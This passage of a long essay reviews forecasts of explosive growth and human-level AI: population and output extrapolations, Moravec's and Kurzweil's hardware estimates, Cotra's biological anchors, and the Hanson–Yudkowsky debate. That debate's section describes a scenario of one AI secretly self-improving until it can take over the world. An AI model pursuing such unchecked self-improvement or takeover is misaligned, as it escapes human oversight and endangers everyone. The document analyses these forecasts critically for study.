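with the years counted down to late 2026. Each time the remaining period halves, the population roughly doubles. They also offered a mechanism. Animals in a crowded environment compete, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might become better at keeping its members alive. The typical error was about 7%, and the date seemed stable. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the population figures of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

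### The population formula after its date

The formula's final day was 13 November 2026, when there were about 8.3 billion people, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The formula had looked very good for a long time, though. Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between publication and the final date, the actual population was higher than the formula predicted. The formula gives about 5.6 billion for that point. The actual population soon fell behind. The formula gives 7 billion for mid-2000, when the actual figure was about 6.2 billion, and 29 billion for mid-2020, when it was 7.9 billion.

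Checking growth rates would have revealed the problem much earlier. The formula requires population to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960 and by 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, faster than the formula required at the time, then fell to about 1.5% by 1994, half the required rate. Because the rapid growth of the 1960s had put population ahead of the formula, anyone who checked only the number of people would have missed the slowdown for a quarter of a century.

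According to the economist David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the slowdown came from birth rates, which fell from an average of 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology made skills more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. Nothing in the formula represented that choice, and its close fit to two thousand years of data could not have shown that parents would make it.

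TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as tongue-in-cheek and as a call to do something about population growth. The test is therefore a fair test of the curve, but not of what von Foerster believed.

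### From population to output

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered a firmer explanation for the acceleration. When people live near subsistence, extra output feeds extra people. More people have more ideas, and an idea can raise output everywhere because one person's use of it doesn't stop others from using it. Population growth should then rise with population. Kremer fitted this equation to estimates going back a million years and, with data up to 1960, got a B of 1.22. His explanation also helps explain the failure after 1960. It depends on people turning extra output into more children, and in the twentieth century they increasingly turned it into higher incomes instead.

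This suggests tracking output instead of population, since a richer world can spend more on research even if it has fewer children. Roodman did so with a series from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model adds random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift all of later history. He estimated B at 0.55. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), his plain-language account, gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, give or take 16 years, and a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes. That probability depends on the equation having the right form, which is itself in doubt.

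The date depends heavily on a recovery in growth. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7% a year. At that rate, with B = 0.55, the formula for the time remaining puts infinity roughly 50 years after 2019, close to 2070. To get there by 2047, the economy would already have to be growing by about 6.5% a year. Roodman's full model is more complicated, but his own checks support the same conclusion. He refitted the model at successive dates, using only earlier data each time. Output was far above the model's typical forecast in 1820, 1870 and 1913, but every figure since 1990 has been below it.

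The predicted date has also moved later as more data has been added. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047. A forecast whose date moves back 16 years in 19 is hard to distinguish from a forecast of steady growth. With De Long's figures, also up to 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed. Applied to population instead of output, the method gives 2175, about 150 years after von Foerster's date.

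Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He reads the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could shoot upward or collapse. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them, and the explosion turns into a crash. That reading is sensible, but it no longer gives a date for the change, or even its direction.

### How much the record can support

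Hanson had only two economic transitions to work with, which sped up growth 246-fold and 144-fold. If these are random draws from a distribution in which the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a bell curve, the standard 95% range for the next draw runs from growth slowing by about half to growth speeding up more than 60,000-fold. Adding the figure for animal brains narrows the range to between 40-fold and 760-fold. Most of the precision therefore comes from that figure, though Hanson conceded that animal brains are not directly comparable with world output.

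The method would have had mixed success in 1700. The jump from hunting to farming implies that the economy should double in just under four years in the next mode. World output has doubled every 15 to 20 years in the industrial era, so the estimate is off by a factor of four or five, which is respectable given that growth was about to speed up roughly sixtyfold. The timing would have been much further off, because if farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, the industrial era would have begun around the year 3200.

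In a different test, Hanson fitted his models only to data before 1900. The four-term sum forecast a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise in his series. The CES version, which he preferred, forecast only a 22-fold rise. The four-term sum's result is impressive, but the industrial speed-up was already well under way in 1900, so the test shows that the model can follow a transition once it has started, which is much easier than predicting one.

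The ancient data are also less reliable than they appear. De Long noted that nearly all long-run population estimates lie close together, but Roodman explains that scholars have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures. Angus Maddison, whose work underlies most long-run estimates of output, relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Kremer and Roodman used the same atlas. One of Hanson's two prehistoric figures, half a million people around 750,000 BC, seems to contain a mistake, because the area and density stated in the calculation behind it multiply to 9.65 million.

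Errors of this size change the main results surprisingly little. If 100,000 people had been alive two million years ago instead of 10,000, the hunting economy would have doubled about every 375,000 years instead of every 230,000, which is still extremely slow. When Roodman scaled his ancient figures up or down by their estimated uncertainty, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

The errors matter more for choosing between growth modes and continuous acceleration. That choice depends on whether the growth rate was steady or slowly rising during the farming era, and so on the shape of the series between about 5000 BC and 1700. De Long's method shows income per person rising from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years AD, while Maddison's later estimates show it falling slightly. Roodman filled the gaps between known dates by assuming that income rose and fell with population, so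 income drops after the Black Death in his series, although historians think Europeans became richer then.

Goodness of fit can't settle whether past growth followed a hyperbola or a series of exponentials. Hanson found that the best hyperbola had an average error of 10%, against less than 2% for his own models, and that this hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. But four exponential terms have eight adjustable numbers, many more than a hyperbola has, and extra numbers nearly always improve a fit. Roodman's model has only four adjustable numbers, and actual history stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories it simulates.

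New data fit both poorly. In Hanson's CES model, growth around 2020 should be about halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or nearly 6% a year. Actual growth was under 4%. Part of the difference arises because De Long's preferred series includes an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. That adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, which isn't enough to explain the whole difference.

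Neither curve includes a cause for the next speed-up, and Hanson proposed one separately in IEEE Spectrum. He argued that improving a single sector could not cause a speed-up, because farming, energy, transport and the rest are each a small share of a rich economy. But wages make up about two-thirds of income, so machines that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything. He thought the most likely route was to copy human brains into computers. Today's AI systems were developed differently, but the argument doesn't depend on the route. It is a good argument, and economists have since developed it in models of automated research, but it doesn't rely on the historical pattern of growth. That pattern adds only a guess about the size and date of the jump, which are the parts with the weakest support.

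### The case for a weak prior

Hanson replied to such doubts that only a fool would confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that it is also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". In the abstract of a later version of his paper, he makes the suitably modest claim that the record "weakly suggests" a growth mode in which the economy doubles in days.

Karnofsky makes a stronger version of this reply in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*. He accepts that the data could fit either continuous acceleration or separate growth modes, and that there is no strong reason for the modes to follow a regular pattern. He still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, and points out that both readings allow for explosive growth this century. He adds that under either reading, the record of steady growth covers only a small part of history, which makes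 it weaker evidence that steady growth will continue.

Karnofsky is right about that. The best use of the long-run data is to show that growth has changed enormously before, so a forecaster shouldn't give another change a probability near zero. The agreement between the two readings about this century adds very little evidence, because both rest on the same population estimates and the same two revolutions. The slowdown since the 1960s should also lower the odds somewhat, at least for anyone who counted the earlier acceleration as evidence.

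A prior is only useful if later evidence can change it, and a transition "within the next century" gives observers very little to check. But in Hanson's account, there is an earlier sign: if a new mode starts as a small sector inside the old economy, that sector should already be growing at roughly the new mode's rate. From about 1750 the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while the world economy still took around a century to double. The economy later grew about as fast as the journals had. In 2000 Hanson's candidate for the next such sector was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. But he warned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy begins to limit them.

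## Dating human-level AI from the growth of computing power

Other forecasters used the growth of computer hardware to date human-level AI directly. They estimated how much computation the human brain performs, measured how fast computation was getting cheaper, and calculated when a machine with the brain's computing power would be affordable. Vinge relied on this kind of estimate but did not make one himself. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the calculation, the inventor Ray Kurzweil added a theory of why the trend would continue, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used the method to produce a full probability forecast.

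### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina because robot-vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

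The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year in the late 1990s. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* mentions a new $1,600 laptop that ran just over 500 million instructions per second. At that price, $1,000 bought about 300 million, so human-level computing power for $1,000 was some 18 doublings away. Moravec expected it in the 2020s. Counting from 1999, it would arrive in 2017 if computing power doubled every year, in 2026 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2036 if it doubled every two years.

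The estimate of the brain's computing power was very uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls getting one trillion operations per second in 1974 by counting switching events in the brain. In the mid-1980s he got ten trillion by scaling up the retina by number of neurons, and in the 1990s a hundred trillion by scaling it up by volume. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 article, objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He counted signals between groups of cortical neurons instead and got 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. But because computing power grows exponentially, a hundredfold error shifts the date by fewer than seven doublings, or 7 to 13 years. The date is therefore fairly insensitive to the estimate for the brain, but very sensitive to the growth rate.

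Moravec also offered chess as a check. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using specialised chips equivalent to about three trillion instructions per second. That was a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

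This method assumes that someone will have written adequate software by the time the hardware is cheap. Moravec defended the assumption with the history of AI research. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers spent those decades using machines that ran about a million instructions per second, because their budgets for each machine shrank as fast as prices did. Once their computers improved in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars long distances.

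Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, replied that AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the obstacle there. Most had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster machines would not necessarily supply. Moravec answered that the researchers had misjudged their problems, since most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more power, but he still considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI". Hanson's objection was reasonable at the time, but Moravec's answer has held up better, because systems trained with huge amounts of computation later acquired much of the knowledge that researchers had tried to enter by hand.

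Moravec himself expected a delay between the arrival of the hardware and human-level AI. *Rise of the Robots* predicts that robot brains will start to rival human intelligence by 2050, two decades or more after $1,000 would buy the necessary computing power. He had a measured trend to support the hardware date, but no comparable measurement for the length of the delay.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

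Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Any single technology, such as the shrinking of transistors, follows an S-curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off. As it nears its limit, another replaces it and the overall growth continues. Kurzweil counted five such technologies in computing since the 1890 US census. In his data on 49 machines, the computing speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2001.

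His model explains the acceleration with three quantities. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N the spending on computation. Then

V = aW and dW/dt = bNV,

where a and b are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abNW, so knowledge grows at the rate abN. Constant spending produces ordinary exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. All the acceleration therefore comes from rising spending, which should make computers improve faster and faster. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites is a problem for this model, because it merely kept Moore's law going at its old pace.

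Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's estimate. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049.

*Halfway to the Singularity*, by Letters from Prometheus, uses Kurzweil's own later data to show that $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the computing power in 2023 that he had projected. If his formula was right for 2001, computing power per dollar doubled about every 18 months after that, whereas he had projected a doubling time of less than a year by 2023. At the slower pace, his target of 10¹⁶ would be reached around 2034. But a hundredth of that target is 10¹⁴, Moravec's figure for the brain. If one operation on a modern chip counts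 as one of Moravec's instructions, the hardware he thought necessary arrived well before 2030. The same data would then make Moravec right and Kurzweil wrong, mainly because they estimated the brain's computing power differently.

Kurzweil called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for human-level AI. He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain's design. He expected that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan the brain from inside. He also mentioned training large neural networks to read the world's documents, which is much closer to how AI has since developed.

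In the same essay, Kurzweil applied the law to the economy, arguing that the Federal Reserve's supposed speed limit of 3.5% annual growth was too low and that the underlying growth rate would double about every decade. Starting from 3.5% in 2001, growth would reach 7% in 2011 and 14% in 2021, then become explosive in the early 2030s. According to FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), US growth from 2002 to 2024 exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

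Kurzweil later acknowledged the puzzle and argued that official output leaves out most of the value of free digital products. He put the annual benefit of social media to Americans at over $1 trillion, which would be about 5% of US output in 2019. Even if all of that benefit had appeared within fifteen years, it would have added only about a third of a percentage point to annual growth. The forecast missed by much more than that, even though the technological trend behind it largely continued. We can infer little about growth from a trend in computing power without knowing how much the rest of the economy gains from cheaper computation.

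### S-curves and chosen milestones

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has argued for decades that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Anything that grows under competition, in his view, eventually meets a limit. In the standard S-curve, a quantity y with a ceiling L grows at the rate

r(1 − y/L).

At 1% of the ceiling, the proportional growth rate is still 99% of its maximum, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. Data from this stage fit an exponential almost perfectly and are of very little use for estimating where the ceiling is.

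Modis's own method has the same weakness. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%. Adoption in the United States is now about 92%. An S-curve at least suits a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, but Fisher and Severini argue that fitting one to the whole of history assumes what it is meant to explain. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off and says he and Modis disagree only about when the whole sequence will. That describes their dispute fairly, but Kurzweil still needs a reason to expect the next technology to arrive on time. Five successful replacements in computing are some evidence that it will, but not enough to establish a law.

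Kurzweil also extended his curve far beyond computing, to a series of milestones that runs from the first cells through body plans, *Homo sapiens* and the wheel to the World Wide Web. The gaps between them shrink towards the present, which he took as evidence of acceleration. Historians object that the pattern depends on which events are chosen. People remember recent events in more detail, so a list of "major" events becomes denser near its author's own time, and a Roman who chose events this way would have found a singularity in ancient Rome. If someone today picks events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago, each gap is half the previous one and the series converges on the present.

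The historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest forecasts of this type. He extrapolated the doubling of coal extraction into a general law and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The objection about milestones seriously weakens the cosmic version of Kurzweil's law. It weakens his computing curve much less because that curve plots a measured quantity, although he chose the 49 famous machines used to measure it.

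### Testing cost forecasts on past data

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested how well such trends predict future costs, using historical records for 53 technologies. At each point in a record, they estimated the average rate of improvement using only the preceding years, extended it and compared the forecast with what happened. Their model assumes that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage on average, with random shocks that permanently raise or lower it.

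Two kinds of error then accumulate: future shocks add up, and any mistake in the estimated rate repeats every year. In the simplest version of the model, the typical error of a forecast T years ahead is

K × √(T + T²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of years used to estimate the trend. The error is in the logarithm of cost, so it acts as a multiplying factor. With five years of data, the square root is about 1.1 for a one-year forecast, 3.2 for five years and 10 for twenty. A twenty-year forecast is thus about nine times as uncertain as a one-year forecast. Shocks that persist from one year to the next make the errors somewhat larger. After Farmer and Lafond adjusted for how volatile each technology was, the errors of very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

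When a technology improves as fast as computing, a large error in its forecast cost means only a small error in the date when it reaches a given cost. Suppose the cost halves every 18 months, with yearly shocks of about 25%. A thirty-year forecast based on twenty years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of about nine on cost, but by less than five years on the date. Moravec's successful hardware forecast is consistent with this. Kurzweil's hundredfold error is considerably larger, and he had extrapolated a rise in the growth rate as well as the growth itself.

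These tests are good evidence for short and medium-term forecasts of cost. They probably make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because long cost records exist mainly for technologies that succeeded. Such a forecast also predicts only the cost of a calculation, and none of the 53 records could show how many calculations a machine needs to think like a person.

### Cotra's biological anchors

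Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, addressed that question at Open Philanthropy's request (Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*). It estimated the total computation needed to *train* a mind with the methods of 2020, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to *run* one. This is an improvement because neural networks get their abilities through training, so money spent on computation also buys much of the software.

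Nobody knew how much training would be enough, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology. Epoch AI gives their median estimates in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and the weight each one received:

| Anchor | What sets the training computation | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% |
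| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The "horizon" is how much experience a system needs before its performance shows whether a change has made it better or worse. That feedback is immediate for a program that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company. Cotra named the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty. The medians span a factor of ten trillion (10^13).

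Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the training. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Together these rates multiply effective computation by about 2.5 each year. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 50% by 2052 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

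### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that brains and computers use both energy and computation differently, and that how much computation a task takes depends on what the designers know. Good enough ideas might make human-level AI possible with far less computation than any anchor implies, while even a vast amount might achieve nothing without them. He also expected researchers to find new methods well before 2050 if the existing ones were going to take that long.

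Karnofsky replied that the anchors are more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. Cold Takes lists conclusions that don't depend on most of Cotra's assumptions, such as that even the most demanding anchors will probably become affordable this century. The argument is that if blind evolution produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ operations, engineers who can use as many should be able to do so too.

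*Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* points out that the upper bound in this reply holds only if researchers can specify a range of designs that contains a workable one and that they can search efficiently. Nobody knows how to do that, so the software problem remains in a subtler form. Yudkowsky was right that the brain's computation doesn't determine when human-level AI will arrive. But his argument doesn't settle whether growth in computing power predicts progress in practice, and so far it has done so quite well.

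### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) concludes that Cotra's main mistake was underestimating the rate of algorithmic progress. It draws on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI data with her assumptions and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model. Effective computation had grown about 10.7-fold a year, combining a 3.6-fold increase in computing power with a threefold gain from better algorithms. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. Her estimates for spending and hardware prices were fairly close, although she left out the trend towards longer training runs.

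Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on narrow benchmarks would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this image recognition task, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

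The forecast depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches that anchor in about 2049. At 10.7-fold a year it does so in 2031, close to the 2030 that Crox got by putting the new data into Davidson's model. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The dates for the lifetime and evolution anchors are 32 years apart at the slower rate but only 12 years apart at the faster one, in 2025 and 2037. Neither spending nor electricity supply could sustain the faster rate indefinitely, so the 2037 date is optimistic.

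Other critics had seen the weakness earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model rested on one or two rough guesses, though he worried more about Moore's law than about algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the forecast was overconfident because it used single numbers for key growth rates instead of ranges. Using ranges would have given more probability to dates before 2031, which received only about 10%.

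*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the retrospective is too lenient on Cotra, because estimating the computation required is the hard part and she got it badly wrong. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised the model, replaced its anchors with his own estimates. He later led *AI 2027*, a forecast that draws on trends in what AI systems can do. Nobody can yet say how wrong the anchors were, because no transformative model exists to compare them with. For the same reason, the corrected date of 2030 can only be compared with other people's current forecasts, and agreement with those is much weaker support than agreement with an event.

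A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have favoured a respectable date, in which case a better figure for algorithms would have led Cotra to adjust something else. There is no direct evidence of this, but these models have enough uncertain inputs to allow it. Moravec's forecasts show how a date can stay nearly the same while its inputs change. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the acceptable price of a computer to match it from $10,000 to $1,000. Together these changes required a hundred times more computing power per dollar, yet the date remained close to 2030. He had a legitimate reason to keep it there, since new data showed computing costs falling faster, but the date's stability was not evidence that the calculation was reliable.

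### The dates in December 2026

Human-level AI around 2030 now looks far more plausible than it did when any of these forecasts appeared. In January 2026, FAI cited one model's prediction of fully automated AI programmers by 2031 and a forecasting site's prediction of "strong" general AI in 2033. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Moravec's 2050 may be too late for intellectual work, though he expected physical and social skills to be among the last that machines would master.

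If human-level AI arrives around 2030, that alone won't show that the reasoning behind the predicted dates was sound. Kurzweil would be roughly right about AI even though he overestimated the fall in hardware prices, misjudged economic growth and expected the software to come mainly from brain scans. Moravec deserves more credit, because he also got much of the process right. He expected learning to replace hand-written programs, and imagined that factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's brain, would train software for other machines to copy. Such a computer would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, close to the 2.5 × 10²⁴ that Google used to train its language model PaLM in 2022. But PaLM was well short of human-level AI, so this similarity doesn't show how much computation would be enough.

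If human-level AI arrived around 2030, that would be good evidence for the belief all three forecasters shared, that computing power largely sets the pace of AI. It would be very weak evidence for any particular estimate of the brain's computing power, because at recent growth rates, anchors that differ by a factor of ten trillion give dates only about twelve years apart.

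## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate over tested and untested concepts

A forecast date for human-level AI leaves open how fast the world would change afterwards, and whether one machine or the whole economy would drive the change. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about both questions in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. They debated in person in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They kept returning to the question of method. Self-improving AI has no close precedent, so a forecaster must either borrow concepts from other fields or invent new ones that nobody has tested.

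### The claim

Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which both men called "foom". He meant that a single AI would improve itself, in weeks or hours instead of years or decades, until it could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. Hanson wrote in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013) that, on this view, a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement could become able to take over the world in a weekend.

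Hanson guessed that this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, or some sixty doublings, one every 2.8 hours. He assumed that an AI able to overpower everyone in the world must be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, because there are nearly ten billion people, and that it would start out well below one person. Yudkowsky thought the figure was too high. He pictured some years of development up to a critical point, then improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI mastered molecular nanotechnology, and more after that. He added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

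This brings the two men much closer on speed. Growing by six orders of magnitude in two years means doubling about every five weeks, and Hanson had extrapolated that the whole world economy would double faster than that. Their main disagreement was about whether the growth would be local. Hanson pointed out that if other people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

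### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky compared evolution, people and AI by their power of *optimisation*, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Almost no random arrangement of a car's atoms could travel, so whatever produced the car must have done a lot of optimising. He described history as a chain in which evolution designed brains, brains developed methods such as science, those methods produced knowledge, and people used the knowledge to build things. None of this changed the brain itself much. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would use the knowledge at the end of the chain to improve the thinking that produced it.

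He illustrated the effect with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total receipts grow in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner reinvests it, they grow in proportion to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which is exponential growth. More generally, feedback turns a process y = f(t) into

dy/dt = f(y).

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could predict a real AI by solving such an equation, and the result depends almost entirely on f. If progress without feedback is exponential, y = e^t, then feedback gives dy/dt = e^y, and a system that starts at zero reaches infinity at t = 1. If progress without feedback is logarithmic, feedback gives dy/dt = ln y. A system at level 10 then grows by 23% per unit of time, and one at level 1,000 by only 0.7%. Yudkowsky accepted that self-improvement could stall. For example, a program that speeds up other programs can speed itself up once, but running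 it on itself again brings no further gain.

He therefore needed evidence that better minds do not become much harder to design, and he took it from human evolution. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and each step towards modern humans did not take ten times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky concluded that evolution had not met diminishing returns in improving brains by the time it reached human level. He thought brains could be improved well beyond that level because human thinking has so many visible flaws.

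Hanson answered that a fourfold difference in size was far from enough to show this, and that someone who can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy may still have no idea how to make a car. The chimpanzee comparison also attributes to the brain things that people learned from one another. In the 2011 debate, Hanson argued that humans with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to ordinary humans with their accumulated culture. The comparison is good evidence that a modest change in a brain can eventually have enormous effects, but, like Vinge's analogy with evolution, it is poor evidence of how soon they would come.

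Yudkowsky's other argument for speed was that a modern processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered that range quite narrow in computer steps, so he thought self-improvement would probably be either much slower or much faster. Hanson compared this to a start-up that concludes it is a good investment because half of its possible models show explosive sales, when very few million-dollar investments ever earn billions. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google had managed it. Hanson answered that he did not deny that explosive growth can happen, but that the existence of models predicting it is not much evidence that it will. Hanson was right, because Yudkowsky's argument assumes that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and because factories and experiments do not run at the speed of a processor.

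### Hanson's case

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve one another and keep the gains to itself until it could dominate most industries. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 he proposed building computer tools that would help a team build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing, but the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

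Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. He thought minds were like cities in this respect. A good city depends on getting many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one town suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting", since a mouse does not improve the brain of the person using it. Engelbart's team is fair evidence that a feedback loop is not enough for a takeoff, but much weaker evidence about a loop in which the tools eventually replace their designers.

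Hanson also relied on the three great speed-ups he saw in history: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their closest rivals almost completely, but the gains from farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. He listed conditions that would make the winner of a technological race more or less dominant. A winner gains more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less when competitors can copy one another or share standards. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but added how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve itself, which he expected to outweigh the rest.

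He also doubted that AIs could copy one another. Two systems with different designs would store what they learned in incompatible forms, so each would find it easier to improve itself than to sell its improvements. A trend across three transitions is weak evidence, but this part of the dispute could be tested long before any takeoff because it concerned how AI projects would develop.

### Testing near and applying far

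Hanson objected more generally that Yudkowsky's concepts had not been shown to work on any other problem. In the 2008 post "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson wrote that it is "way too easy" to generate new theories, and that they should be tested on nearby cases, where data are plentiful. On this view, someone who doubts that prediction markets can forecast distant events should first test them on many short-term questions, and someone who explains empty regions of the universe with a new kind of matter should look for that matter nearby.

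Hanson calls a concept a *vetted abstraction* if a research community has tested it on many real problems. In 2013, he argued that most of the abstractions used to forecast an AI takeoff should come from growth economics, because it studies how large systems expand their general capacity to do things. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he says the lack of vetting is his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggests checking a concept against known examples and, where two concepts cover the same case, seeing whether they agree. Optimisation does poorly on such tests. Economists have rough figures for output, but nobody can measure how much optimisation went into a cat or a bridge.

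Yudkowsky asked how a forecaster using only concepts tested beforehand could have predicted the effects of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that such a forecaster might not have done a decent job. This is a serious limitation of relying only on tested concepts, because the approach may fail for the kind of event they were debating. But an untested concept would not necessarily have done better, since the forecaster could have invented many and would have had little basis for choosing the right one.

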